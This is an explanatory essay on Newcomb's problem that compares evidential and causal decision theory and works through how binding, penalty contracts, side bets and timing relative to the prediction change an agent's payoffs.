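# Commitments and side bets in decision problems with a predictor

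## Newcomb's problem and the points where an outside arrangement can enter

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will bring. A predictor forecasts the agent's choice and sets her rewards accordingly before she chooses. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Philosophers still disagree about the answer and have built related problems around the same kind of predictor.

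Most of the debate about Newcomb's problem takes the problem as given and asks what the agent should choose. But she might try to change the problem. She could have someone remove one of her options before the predictor examines her, sign a contract that makes one choice expensive, or bet with a bystander that the predictor has predicted her choice incorrectly. The effects of these arrangements are easy to misjudge because they may change the rewards, the prediction, or both.

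### The boxes and the order of events

The agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, which she can see. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever she finds inside. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected her to two-box (or, in Nozick's version, to leave the choice to chance). She knows all of this except what the forecast was. With M for the million and K for the thousand, the notation of *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), the payoffs are:

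| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

The order of events matters as much as the sums. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a facility that people walk through, where things happen in this order:

1. The predictor examines the agent, and may also look into her history: her age, her grades, perhaps measurements of her brain.
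2. The predictor forecasts her choice.
3. The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Nobody can change the contents afterwards.
4. The agent deliberates, with as much time and paper as she wants.
5. She chooses.

Neal insists on ample time at the fourth step. If the agent thought before the forecast, her thoughts might influence it, and the conflict that makes the problem interesting could disappear. Readers of *Scientific American* noticed this too, and in 1974 Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's response to their letters. Several readers said they would try to settle on one-boxing if the predictor was still gathering data when they began to think, and would otherwise take both boxes. Some hoped to settle on one box and then switch at the last minute. Nozick commented that they gave the predictor too little credit.

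The predictor is good but not perfect. Its reliability, R, is the probability that the prediction is right, given the choice made. Neal takes R to be the same for both choices, so at R = 0.9, nine in ten one-boxers find the million and nine in ten two-boxers find an empty box. An outside observer could measure R from past cases, but the agent has to work with her credence (her degree of belief, expressed as a probability). Neal therefore adds the condition that, given either choice and everything she knows while deliberating, her credence that the prediction is right should equal R.

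That condition can easily fail. Suppose the predictor asked her only whether she is a philosophy student. If she is, and she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is probably empty. One-boxing would then no longer be a sign that the million is there. The same problem arises with outside arrangements, because a contract she has signed is another thing she knows about herself. If the predictor's 90% record comes only from people without contracts, its accuracy for people with them is unknown.

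Nozick thought the puzzle needed a predictor who was almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if R were 0.6. Neal doubts this, and points out that 0.9 is considered high enough in much of the later literature.

### What the two theories recommend

Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act that is best in expectation, given the news that one has chosen it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the quantity to maximize as E(U | A = a), the expected payoff U conditional on the act A being a. At R = 0.9 the news that she one-boxes makes it 90% likely that the million is in the box, and the news that she two-boxes makes it 10% likely:

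- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by a wide margin. It would do so with a far worse predictor. One-boxing has the higher value whenever RM > (1 − R)M + K, which rearranges to R > 1/2 + K/(2M). With these sums the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin flip. If the million were only ten times the sure sum, the threshold would still be just 0.55. (All this assumes that she cares only about the money, and about each dollar equally.)

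Causal decision theory (CDT) says to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Sjölander writes the expected value of an act a as E(U(a)), where U(a) is the payoff the agent would get if an outside intervention set her act to a. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT weighs each state of the world by a causal probability, where EDT uses an ordinary conditional one. The agent's choice has no effect on what is already in the box, so CDT gives the box the same chance p of being full whichever act she is considering. One-boxing is then worth pM and two-boxing pM + K.

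Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is, so the comparison doesn't depend on R. R does affect how much she expects to get. At R = 0.9, if she thinks she is equally likely to one-box or two-box, p is 0.5, and one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she is sure that she will two-box, p falls to 0.1, and the values are $100,000 and $101,000. She can see that most people who reason as she does leave with $1,000. In Gardner's column, Nozick says that such people expect the poor result and still think it best to take both boxes.

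The reason is dominance. One act dominates another when it pays more in every column of the table, and two-boxing pays K more whatever the predictor has predicted. But dominance depends on what the columns stand for. Nozick also arranged the same four payoffs under the headings "he predicts correctly" and "he predicts incorrectly". In that table, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing, and neither act dominates. A causal decision theorist has a principled reason to prefer the first table, because her choice affects whether the prediction is correct but not what was predicted.

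Nozick supported the causal reading with a story about heredity. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a tendency towards scholarly pursuits. The son would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he might reason that he should play baseball because choosing scholarship would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice changes the son's estimate of who his father is, but it cannot change who his father is. Nozick conceded, however, that resemblance to a clear case is not enough to settle an unclear one, because whatever makes the first case clear might also be a reason for deciding the two cases differently.

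One-boxers reply that people who one-box do much better on average. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to the magazine, objected that this compares the average payoffs of two groups of people, when the question is what each choice would pay one given person. His objection is close to the centre of the disagreement, which continues. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31.2% towards one. The magazine's readers had favoured one box, by 89 letters to 37 among the first 148 that tried to resolve the paradox.

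### Three places to intervene

An outside arrangement can remove an option, change an option's payoffs, or change what the agent gains or loses when the prediction is right or wrong. In the payoff table, these changes delete a row, change the amounts in a row, or change the amounts along a diagonal.

A commitment is a step taken now that removes a later option or makes it more expensive, and binding is a commitment that removes the option altogether. For instance, the agent might have a locksmith permanently seal the transparent box before her examination. This leaves only the top row of the table and costs her at most K. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers agents who learn of the set-up before the prediction and bind themselves to one-box in this way. The term "binding" comes from a wider dispute about decision rules that lead agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves.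 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that such disasters do not count against a rule. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) argues that their claim should be rejected.

Other arrangements leave both options open but change what they pay. Under a penalty contract, the agent forfeits a sum to a third party if she makes a named choice. For example, promising to pay her neighbour $2,000 if she takes both boxes lowers each payoff in the bottom row by $2,000 and leaves the top row unchanged. A side bet is a wager outside the original problem whose payout depends on her choice, the prediction or both. It can change the payoffs in a similar way. If she bets a friend that she will one-box, her winnings are added to each payoff in the top row and her stake is subtracted from each payoff in the bottom row.

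Richard Miles, another correspondent in Gardner's column, proposed a more drastic arrangement in which the agent, before choosing, sells whatever money her choice will bring for a flat $10,000. Her payoff is then $10,000 in all four cells, so she has no financial reason to prefer either choice, and the buyer takes over the risk. Whether the buyer gets a good deal depends on what he expects her to do and how good the predictor is. At R = 0.9, the contents are worth $101,000 on average even if she two-boxes, so she has sold far too cheaply. If the predictor is right 999 times in 1,000, the contents of a two-boxer's boxes are worth only $2,000 on average, and the buyer has overpaid.

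The last kind is a bet on the predictor's accuracy. The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a case called Newcomb insurance, which Neal examines at length. After the agent has chosen, but before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether the predictor was right about her choice. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 if it was and loses $75 if it was not. In the payoff table above, this bet would add $25 to the top-left and bottom-right cells, where prediction and choice agree, and subtract $75 from the other two. Once she has chosen, a bet on the contents of the opaque box is equivalent to a bet on accuracy. If she took one box, a full opaque box means that the predictor was right, and if she took both, it means that the predictor was wrong.

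### Timing and the predictor's knowledge

What any of these arrangements achieves depends on two further questions: does it come before the prediction, and can the predictor know of it?

Sealing the transparent box before the predictor examines the agent might get her the million, but sealing it after the predictor has filled the opaque box costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. In Sjölander's causal diagram, no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, but arrows can run to both from earlier causes, such as the agent's education or the decision theory she follows. An early commitment is another such cause, and it needs to influence the forecast only slightly. Sjölander compares the earnings of a population that follows EDT and one-boxes with those of a population that follows CDT and two-boxes. The one-boxers earn more if switching from CDT to EDT lowers the probability of a two-boxing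 forecast by more than K/M, where K is the $1,000 and M is the million, so the threshold is one in a thousand. The same arithmetic should hold for any early step that gives up K for a better chance at M.

But an early step is no use if the predictor cannot detect it. If the agent signs her penalty contract in secret, and the predictor goes only by age and education, she gets the same forecast as she would have without the contract and has only made two-boxing more expensive for herself. Conversely, the forecast can take account of a contract that does not yet exist, if she has told everyone that she will sign it as soon as the boxes are filled and the predictor believes her. When the time comes to sign, the contract is only a cost under CDT, since signing cannot put money in the box, while under EDT the signature may count as good news about what the box holds.

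When people bet on the predictor's accuracy, its knowledge of the bet matters for another reason, because the prospect of betting may change what people choose. Ahmed stipulates that his predictor neither knows nor cares about the betting stage. Neal seems right to find this strange, because a predictor that works from records of past choices needs records of people who knew they would have to bet. Otherwise, its reliability figure is for the wrong people.

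## Binding oneself before the prediction is made

Suppose the agent hears about the two boxes a week before the predictor examines her, and a locksmith offers to seal the transparent box permanently. When she has to choose, CDT will recommend taking both boxes. Today it recommends accepting the offer, even at a high price. These recommendations don't contradict each other, because sealing a box now and leaving it behind later are different acts with different effects.

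### Why causal decision theory favours binding

Leaving the transparent box behind on the day only causes the agent to lose $1,000. If she seals it a week earlier, she goes into the examination unable to take both boxes. The predictor discovers this (assuming that it can) and forecasts that she will one-box, so it puts the million in the opaque box, and she later collects it. Each step causes the next, so CDT counts the million as an effect of the binding and the lost $1,000 as its cost.

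Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. According to *Pre-commitment*, an online essay, two-boxers typically accept that an early commitment would have won the million, and insist only that it is too late to commit once the predictor has made its forecast.

Schwarz says that an agent who has bound herself is like an automaton. When she reaches the boxes, she carries out her plan without weighing her options, so she one-boxes without deciding to. Schwarz can therefore hold that nobody rationally decides to one-box, while allowing that a rational agent might end up one-boxing.

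A weaker arrangement might not last, because once the predictor has filled the opaque box, a causal reasoner would pay up to $1,000 to break the seal on the transparent box. If breaking it costs $50, she will break it, and a predictor that knows this will expect her to take both boxes.

Someone without a locksmith could try to influence her own later beliefs instead. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* suggests insisting, before the forecast, that the opaque box stand at the far end of an auditorium on top of a magician's trapdoor. When she chooses, she then can't rule out that her choice will affect what is in the box, which gives her a causal reason to one-box. A predictor that knows how she responds to such doubts will put the million in. If she thinks there is a chance d that the contents will be switched to match her choice, one-boxing gains her an expected dM and costs her K, so d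 only has to exceed one in a thousand.

### The most a two-boxer should pay

Let q_b be the chance that the predictor expects one-boxing if the agent binds herself, and q_u the chance that it expects one-boxing if she does not. If she binds herself, she gets only what is in the opaque box, which is worth q_b × M on average. If she stays free, she follows CDT on the day and takes both boxes, which is worth q_u × M + K. The most she should pay to be bound is the difference:

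(q_b − q_u)M − K

The first term is the value of the better forecast, and the second is the sure sum she gives up. With the usual prizes, three cases look like this:

| q_b | q_u | Expected payoff if bound | Expected payoff if free | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.101 | 0.1 | $101,000 | $101,000 | $0 |

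In the middle row the binding has no effect on the forecast, so someone would have to pay her $1,000 to accept it. The same would be true if both chances were 0.9 or both were 0.1. In the bottom row the gap between the two chances is 0.001, which is K/M, so she breaks even. Any larger gap makes a free binding worthwhile.

The increase in the chance of a favourable forecast that binding needs to break even depends on the prizes. *Newcomb's Paradox* (Johnson, 2025) uses a prize of €10,000, a sure sum of €1,000 and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Binding is then worth up to €8,800, but it must raise the chance of a favourable forecast by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile.

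The $799,000 figure assumes that she values every dollar equally. Most people would pay much less, because after paying in advance they would still have a one in ten chance of finding the box empty.

The formula also assumes that she is certain to take both boxes if she stays free. If she would two-box with probability t, binding makes her give up the sure sum only in the cases where she would have taken it, and the price becomes (q_b − q_u)M − tK. Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten about both choices. If she is equally likely to do either, q_u is 0.5 and binding is worth $399,500. Convinced two-boxers should pay the most for binding, while someone sure to one-box anyway should pay nothing, because her t is zero and her q_u is already 0.9.

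For a causal reasoner, q_b and q_u must reflect how binding herself would change the forecast, and past records could mislead her about this. Suppose that 90% of people with sealed boxes have found the million, against 10% of everyone else. If the people who visit locksmiths are mostly people the predictor would have expected to one-box anyway, the seal has little effect, and the gap of 0.8 in the records greatly overstates it. But even an effect of 0.008, one hundredth of that gap, would be worth $7,000 to her after subtracting the $1,000.

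### Once the predictor has made its forecast

If the locksmith arrives after the prediction is made, CDT recommends turning him away even if he charges nothing. The seal can no longer change the prediction, so q_b and q_u are equal in the formula, and binding costs the agent exactly $1,000.

A follower of EDT has little reason to pay the locksmith at any time, as long as the box is opaque. She is going to one-box anyway, and at a reliability of 0.9 she expects $900,000 with or without the seal. She might pay for it if she doubted that she would follow through, or if the predictor were more often right about people with sealed boxes. If it were right about 99% of them and 90% of unbound one-boxers, the seal would be worth $90,000.

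### When both boxes are transparent

This changes if she can see into both boxes. Meacham discusses such a case, which he takes from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. The predictor still puts the million in the first box only if it expects her to take that box alone, but now she sees whether the money is there before choosing. If it is, taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,001,000. If it isn't, taking one box pays nothing and taking both pays $1,000.

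Her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, because she can already see them. So EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes, whatever she sees. A nearly infallible predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories tend to leave with $1,000, while people who would take only the first box no matter what they saw tend to leave with $1,000,000.

The case needs some rules about which agents can take part, since an agent can now base her choice on what she sees. Meacham excludes anyone who would take both boxes if she saw the million in the first box, but only the first box if she saw that it was empty, because she would make any prediction wrong. An agent who would do the reverse would make any prediction right, and Meacham supposes that the predictor then leaves the first box empty.

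A follower of EDT can work all this out before she looks. If she leaves herself free, she knows that she will take both boxes, which is evidence that the predictor expected this and left out the million. If she binds herself to take only the first box, that is evidence that the predictor foresaw the binding and put the million in. With chances of 0.9 and 0.1, she again expects $900,000 if she binds herself and $101,000 if she doesn't, so she should be willing to pay up to $799,000 to be bound.

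It doesn't matter to her whether the predictor has already filled the box. Under EDT, binding can be good news about a forecast made yesterday as well as about one the predictor will make tomorrow. Her deadline is the moment when she sees the contents. For a causal reasoner, the deadline comes when her binding can no longer affect the forecast. At the same chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the value of the locksmith's offer is therefore:

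| When she can bind herself | CDT, either version | EDT, opaque box | EDT, transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| While she can still affect the forecast | $799,000 | $0 | $799,000 |
| After the forecast, before she sees the contents | −$1,000 | $0 | $799,000 |
| After she sees the contents | −$1,000 | Does not arise | −$1,000 |

In the middle row, which may be the strangest, two people stand in front of covered boxes that the predictor filled yesterday. Both know that they will take everything once the covers come off. The EDT follower would pay a large sum to stop herself from doing so, while the CDT follower would pay up to $1,000 to avoid being stopped.

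The transparent version also shows the limits of an older argument about EDT. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis argued that nobody could richly reward choices that go against EDT except by surprise. He imagined a predictor that leaves a million for people who make whichever choice EDT advises against. Such a predictor is impossible, he argued, if the agent knows its policy and trusts its forecasts. Once she believes that a choice comes with a million, making it is excellent news, so EDT recommends it.

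His argument requires her credence in the million to be high if she makes the rewarded choice and low if she makes the other one. When she can see into the box, this condition fails, because her credence is the same whichever choice she considers. She wants to be bound before she looks because she can expect to lose out by following EDT, which will still recommend the losing choice when the time comes.

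People disagree about whether seeing the money should make this difference. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* recommends one box to someone who knows only that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000, but both boxes to someone who can see inside, because seeing the contents removes any doubt about whether the choice could influence them. But when Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed after some discussion that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both were transparent, so few of them were relying on EDT. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there. Schwarz finds this argument most convincing for someone who knows about the problem before the prediction is made. Some of the support for one-boxing may therefore be support for binding oneself to it in advance.

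### A prediction made before the agent's birth

A causal reasoner gets the million only if she has the chance to bind herself early enough. Meacham describes a case where she has no such chance, because the predictor makes its forecast before she is born. Nothing she does can influence the forecast, so q_b and q_u are equal for every binding she could make. CDT tells her never to bind herself and to take both boxes when she reaches them. Since the predictor is nearly perfect, she will almost certainly leave with $1,000.

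Such a predictor would have to work from things that existed before her and later shaped her, such as her parents' genes. A follower of EDT still takes the opaque box alone, because doing so is evidence that the earlier causes were favourable, and she usually finds the million. The causal reasoner replies that she is making the same mistake as the son in Nozick's story about heredity.

Meacham uses the case to answer a defence of CDT. One-boxers often ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so clever. Some two-boxers reply that EDT also leaves its followers poor in certain cases, such as the one with transparent boxes. But a follower of EDT who can bind herself gets the million in that case, whereas being able to bind herself doesn't help a causal reasoner whose predictor finished before she was born. So anyone who accepts the Binding Principle, which says that a theory should not be blamed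 for losses that binding would prevent, can still press the one-boxers' objection against CDT but can no longer turn it against EDT. Meacham himself rejects the principle.

But the case doesn't show that the causal reasoner chose badly, because nothing she could have done at any point would have put the million in the box. Lewis likewise says that two-boxers in general "never were given any choice about whether to have a million." He also admits that one-boxers can consistently find this unpersuasive, and calls the result a standoff.

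### Burgess's two stages

In *The Newcomb problem* (*Synthese*, 2004), Simon Burgess bases a complete answer on timing. He divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has gained the information it will use. In the first stage, the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and she should commit herself to one-boxing. In the second, she should take both boxes.

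He draws the line when the predictor gathers its evidence, which may be before it makes the forecast. If the predictor scans an agent's brain on Monday and makes its forecast on Wednesday, a commitment on Tuesday comes too late, even though nobody has yet put anything in the box. The line may be blurred in practice, since a predictor could collect school records for years and scan the agent's brain last. An agent who commits herself near the end of this period might raise the chance of a favourable forecast by only two percentage points, but by the price formula the commitment would still be worth $19,000.

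Burgess argues that the agent should two-box in the second stage because she should go by the evidence she has while deliberating. On that evidence, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, as it does under CDT. One-boxing seems to be worth $900,000 only if she reasons from evidence she would have if she one-boxed. Burgess calls the $900,000 a "conditional evidence" expected outcome.

This part of Burgess's answer probably won't persuade a follower of EDT. She agrees that the evidence is hypothetical when she deliberates, but thinks she should choose between acts by comparing what each would be evidence for. Burgess may describe the two calculations correctly without showing which of them should guide her. His advice for the first stage doesn't depend on settling this, because a causal reasoner can accept it for the reasons that favour the locksmith.

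The two pieces of advice may be hard to follow together if an agent has no locksmith and commits herself simply by forming an intention to one-box. If she has read Burgess, she knows that she will have reason to take both boxes once the first stage is over. If she expects to act on that reason, it is hard to see how she can sincerely intend to one-box now, and a good predictor will not expect her to. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, points out a similarity to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next day, whether or not she then drinks it. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. Burgess's point is that one can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

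In his analysis of Newcomb's problem, the choice and the prediction have a common cause, which could be the agent's brain state at the end of the first stage. A useful commitment has to change that state enough that she later one-boxes. If it does, she will leave $1,000 behind when she reaches the boxes, contrary to the advice for people in the second stage. If it doesn't, the predictor has no reason to expect her to one-box. So the two pieces of advice work together only for people whose commitments survive their later reasoning, and nobody else can follow the advice to commit.

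### People who learn of the problem too late

The most obvious objection to Burgess is that his first stage is usually over by the time the agent meets the problem. Schwarz notes that in the standard version, the agent doesn't know about the prediction before the predictor makes it. Gallow makes this explicit in *Riches and Rationality*, which describes two people on a television show, Erica and Chloe, who learn how the game works once filming begins "and not before". Erica takes one box and leaves with a million dollars, while Chloe takes both and leaves with ten thousand. Telling Chloe that she should have committed herself last week would not help, because she didn't know there was anything to commit to.

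Burgess's advice to Chloe amounts to two-boxing, which CDT already recommended. One-boxers who think Chloe's result counts against her reasoning will still think so after reading Burgess. His advice does make a difference to people who knew about the problem before the prediction was made and did nothing. They cannot say, as Lewis does, that they never had a choice about the million, because CDT recommended binding themselves while they still could.

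A causal reasoner may also think it very likely, but not certain, that the predictor has already made its prediction. If it has, binding costs her $1,000. If it hasn't, binding raises the chance of a favourable prediction from 0.1 to 0.9, which is worth $800,000 before she subtracts the $1,000. Binding is therefore worthwhile if her credence that the predictor has not yet made its prediction exceeds 1 in 800. The usual descriptions of the problem rule out this doubt by stipulation, but a real person facing a predictor would find it hard to dismiss.

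Burgess's supporters might add that anyone who has read about the problem is in the first stage for every predictor that has not yet examined her. *Why one-box?*, an online forum discussion, makes a similar point for two-boxers, who can agree that the best decision theory to follow from now on is one that one-boxes whenever the prediction still lies ahead. Schwarz reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn goes further and endorses binding oneself in advance to one-box in any Newcomb problem, even without knowing whether one will ever face one.

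A causal reasoner who took up this idea would commit to one-boxing only with predictors that have yet to examine her, since the commitment could affect only their forecasts. With a predictor that already has its information, the commitment would lose her $1,000 and gain nothing, so she would go on taking both boxes and usually get $1,000.

Even with the exception, Schwarz doubts that a general commitment is beneficial. He describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, which has the same two boxes. Here the demon has tried to detect what the agent would do in the original problem. It left the opaque box empty if it found that she would one-box, and put in the million if it found that she would two-box. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since there is no reward for leaving one behind. If the demon's detection is accurate, people committed to one-boxing in the original problem get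 $1,000, and people committed to two-boxing get $1,001,000.

Suppose the predictor and the demon are both right nine times in ten. A commitment to one-box gains $799,000 on average for someone who later faces Newcomb's problem, and loses $800,000 for someone who later faces the Revenge. If we ignore all other situations, the commitment pays only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge. Schwarz sees no way to tell which is more likely without knowing more about the world.

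One reader of his post replied that situations like Newcomb's problem are common, because people often decide how far to trust someone by judging whether she would take advantage of them, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. If that is right, the comparison strongly favours the commitment. Another comment on the post questioned whether these everyday cases have the same structure as Newcomb's problem, since people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other. Someone who values keeping her promise will have a reason to keep it when the time comes, so she doesn't need to bind herself beforehand.

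## Penalty contracts and bets on one's own choice

A penalty contract can have the same effect as a locksmith who takes away one of the agent's options. Both options stay open, but she won't choose one that she has made too expensive. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling used the example of such a contract to explain how a buyer might negotiate a lower price for a house.

### The house buyer's wager

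In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. If the seller knows how much the buyer values the house, the buyer achieves little by announcing a limit of $16,000, since he would clearly rather pay $19,000 than go without it.

Schelling's solution is for the buyer to make the claim true by betting a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he does. Buying the house at $16,000 still leaves him $4,000 better off. At $16,001, it would cost him $21,001, which is more than the $20,000 it is worth to him, so he would walk away. He shows the bet to the seller, who can then accept $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer could also make the claim true by moving his business out of the neighbourhood, so that the house was worth only $16,000 to him, but he would gain nothing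 by doing so.

The forfeit has to be more than $4,000, which is what the buyer would gain by paying just over his limit. With a forfeit of only $3,000, he would still buy at any price below $17,000, and a seller who realized this could hold out for nearly that much.

The bet costs the buyer nothing, because he never pays more than $16,000. But it must be irrevocable and enforceable, and the seller must be able to see it. Schelling also points out that the third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. If the third party accepts, the buyer is no longer committed. Betting with many people would make this harder, since the seller would have to find them all and pay them off.

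### A penalty for taking both boxes

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor takes the place of the seller. It isn't bargaining for anything, but like the seller it acts on what it expects someone else to do. Suppose that before the predictor examines her, the agent signs a contract to pay her neighbour a penalty P if she takes both boxes. With P at $2,000, the payoffs are:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
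|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 − $2,000 = $999,000 | $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000 |

One-boxing now pays $1,000 more in each column, a margin of P − K, so it dominates two-boxing. With a $600 penalty, two-boxing would still dominate by $400, and with a $1,000 penalty the two rows would be identical. Any penalty above K makes one-boxing dominant, regardless of the size of M or the predictor's reliability.

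An agent who keeps the contract pays her neighbour nothing, but she gives up the $1,000 in the transparent box, as she would if a locksmith had sealed it. The price formula for binding therefore applies here too.

The contract and the seal differ in what happens when she reaches the boxes. Unlike Schwarz's automaton, an agent with a penalty contract still has both options, and can think about them for as long as she likes. CDT itself now tells her to one-box, since taking both boxes would gain her $1,000 and cost her $2,000. So she does decide to one-box, and for a causal reason. This needn't embarrass two-boxers, because with these payoffs she no longer faces Newcomb's problem, and both theories give the same advice. (Gregory Kavka, who devised the toxin puzzle, ruled out outside incentives of this kind in his own case.)

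The contract also avoids the difficulty with Burgess's advice to commit early and two-box late. The agent still has a reason to one-box in the second stage, unless she has managed to cancel the contract after the box was filled.

A penalty barely above K is easily outweighed. If a passer-by offers her $1,500 to take both boxes, a $2,000 penalty no longer stops her. A huge penalty is safer against such offers, but it is dangerous for someone who might take both boxes by mistake. If the chance of that is 1%, a $2,000 penalty costs her $20 on average, and a $1,000,000 penalty costs her $10,000.

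A follower of EDT needs the contract only when both boxes are transparent, which is also the only case where she needed the locksmith. Under the contract, she takes only the first box whether she sees the million there (she gets $1,000,000 instead of $999,000) or sees that it is empty (she gets nothing instead of losing $1,000). A predictor that knows about the contract will therefore put the million in.

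### A ticket that pays if she one-boxes

A bet on the agent's own choice works in the same way. Suppose she buys a ticket that pays a prize if she one-boxes and nothing if she doesn't. The ticket lowers every payoff by its price and raises both one-boxing payoffs by the prize. One-boxing then dominates if the prize is more than K. The penalty contract for $2,000 has the same payoffs as a ticket that costs $2,000 and pays $2,000.

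Now suppose that the predictor has already filled the boxes when a friend offers her a ticket with a prize of $10,000. She follows CDT, and until this moment she was 99% sure that she would take both boxes. If p is the chance that the opaque box is full and c is the price of the ticket, she can do four things:

| What she does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Refuses the ticket and takes both boxes | pM + $1,000 |
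| Refuses the ticket and takes one box | pM |
| Buys the ticket and takes one box | pM + $10,000 − c |
| Buys the ticket and takes both boxes | pM + $1,000 − c |

Buying the ticket and taking both boxes wastes the price of the ticket, and refusing it and taking one box gives up $1,000. She therefore either buys the ticket and takes one box or refuses it and takes both. Buying is better whenever the price c is below $9,000, so at any such price she buys the ticket and then takes one box. At $8,900, she ends up with $100 more than she would get by refusing it and taking both boxes.

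The highest price someone will pay for a ticket, divided by the prize, is usually a reasonable measure of her credence that the ticket will win. A person who would pay up to $9,000 for a ticket that pays $10,000 if it rains tomorrow seems to be 90% confident that it will rain. By this measure, the agent is 90% confident that she will one-box. But a moment ago she thought the chance was only 1%, so the ticket should have been worth $100 to her.

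The figure of 0.9 also depends on the size of the prize:

| Prize if she one-boxes | Most she will pay | Price divided by prize |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | 0 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | 0.5 |
| $10,000 | $9,000 | 0.9 |
| $100,000 | $99,000 | 0.99 |

Her opinion about the rain wouldn't vary like this. And if her friend offered her a $10,000 ticket on two-boxing instead, she would pay anything up to the full $10,000, because she would be collecting on something she meant to do anyway. The two ratios are then 0.9 and 1, which add up to 1.9, although she is certain to do exactly one of the two things. (Her friend can't get rich by selling her both tickets. Once she holds the first, the second is worth only $1,000 to her.)

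The price is even stranger if her friend arrives before the predictor examines her, because buying the ticket can then make a prediction of one-boxing more likely. If the chance that the opaque box holds the million is 0.9 when she buys the ticket and 0.1 when she refuses it, buying it and one-boxing is worth $910,000 minus the price, while refusing it and taking both boxes is worth $101,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $809,000 for a ticket that pays at most $10,000.

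When the boxes have already been filled, her limit depends on how much it takes to get her to one-box. For a causal reasoner this is $1,000, the amount by which she prefers two-boxing. A follower of EDT one-boxes without payment, and would switch to two-boxing only if a ticket on two-boxing gained her more than $799,000.

### Credences about one's own acts

Spohn drew a much stronger conclusion from bets like these, arguing in 1977 that an agent's readiness to bet on her own act depends only on what she would gain, not on the odds. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs the argument. The gain is the prize minus the price, and the agent should accept the bet if the gain is big enough to make the act her best option. The causal two-boxer needs a gain of more than $1,000 to one-box. She will pay $8,000 for a prize of $10,000 but not $800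 for a prize of $1,000, although the odds are the same. So no particular odds make her willing to bet. If a credence is just a fair betting rate, she has no credence that she will one-box.

The philosopher Isaac Levi holds a similar view, with the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) asks what someone who prefers act a to act b should pay for a ticket on a. Since she can buy the ticket and then choose a, she should be willing to pay any price up to the prize, and her betting rate for a is 1. (The two-boxer does this when she pays up to $10,000 for a ticket on two-boxing.) If this rate is her credence, she is certain that she will choose a. But Levi also thinks that an agent can choose only among acts that she regards as serious possibilities. Once she is certain of a, b is no longer an option for her, so a theory of rational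 choice has no option to rule out.

Levi accepts that an agent might have such credences while she deliberates, and he doesn't claim that they are incoherent. But he thinks she should not use them to calculate any expected value, which makes them "a useless epiphenomenon". Spohn also has a shorter argument, that someone choosing between two acts compares what she expects to result from each without using the probability that she will choose either one.

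This view limits what the agent can believe about the boxes. Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten, and her credence that she will one-box is x. Her credence that the opaque box is full should then be 0.1 + 0.8x. Conversely, if she is 50% confident that the box is full, she must be 50% confident that she will one-box. So if deliberating leaves her with no credence about her choice, it also leaves her with none about whether the box is full. Levi concludes that cases like Newcomb's problem, where the probabilities commit the agent to a credence about her own choice, are not proper decision problems.

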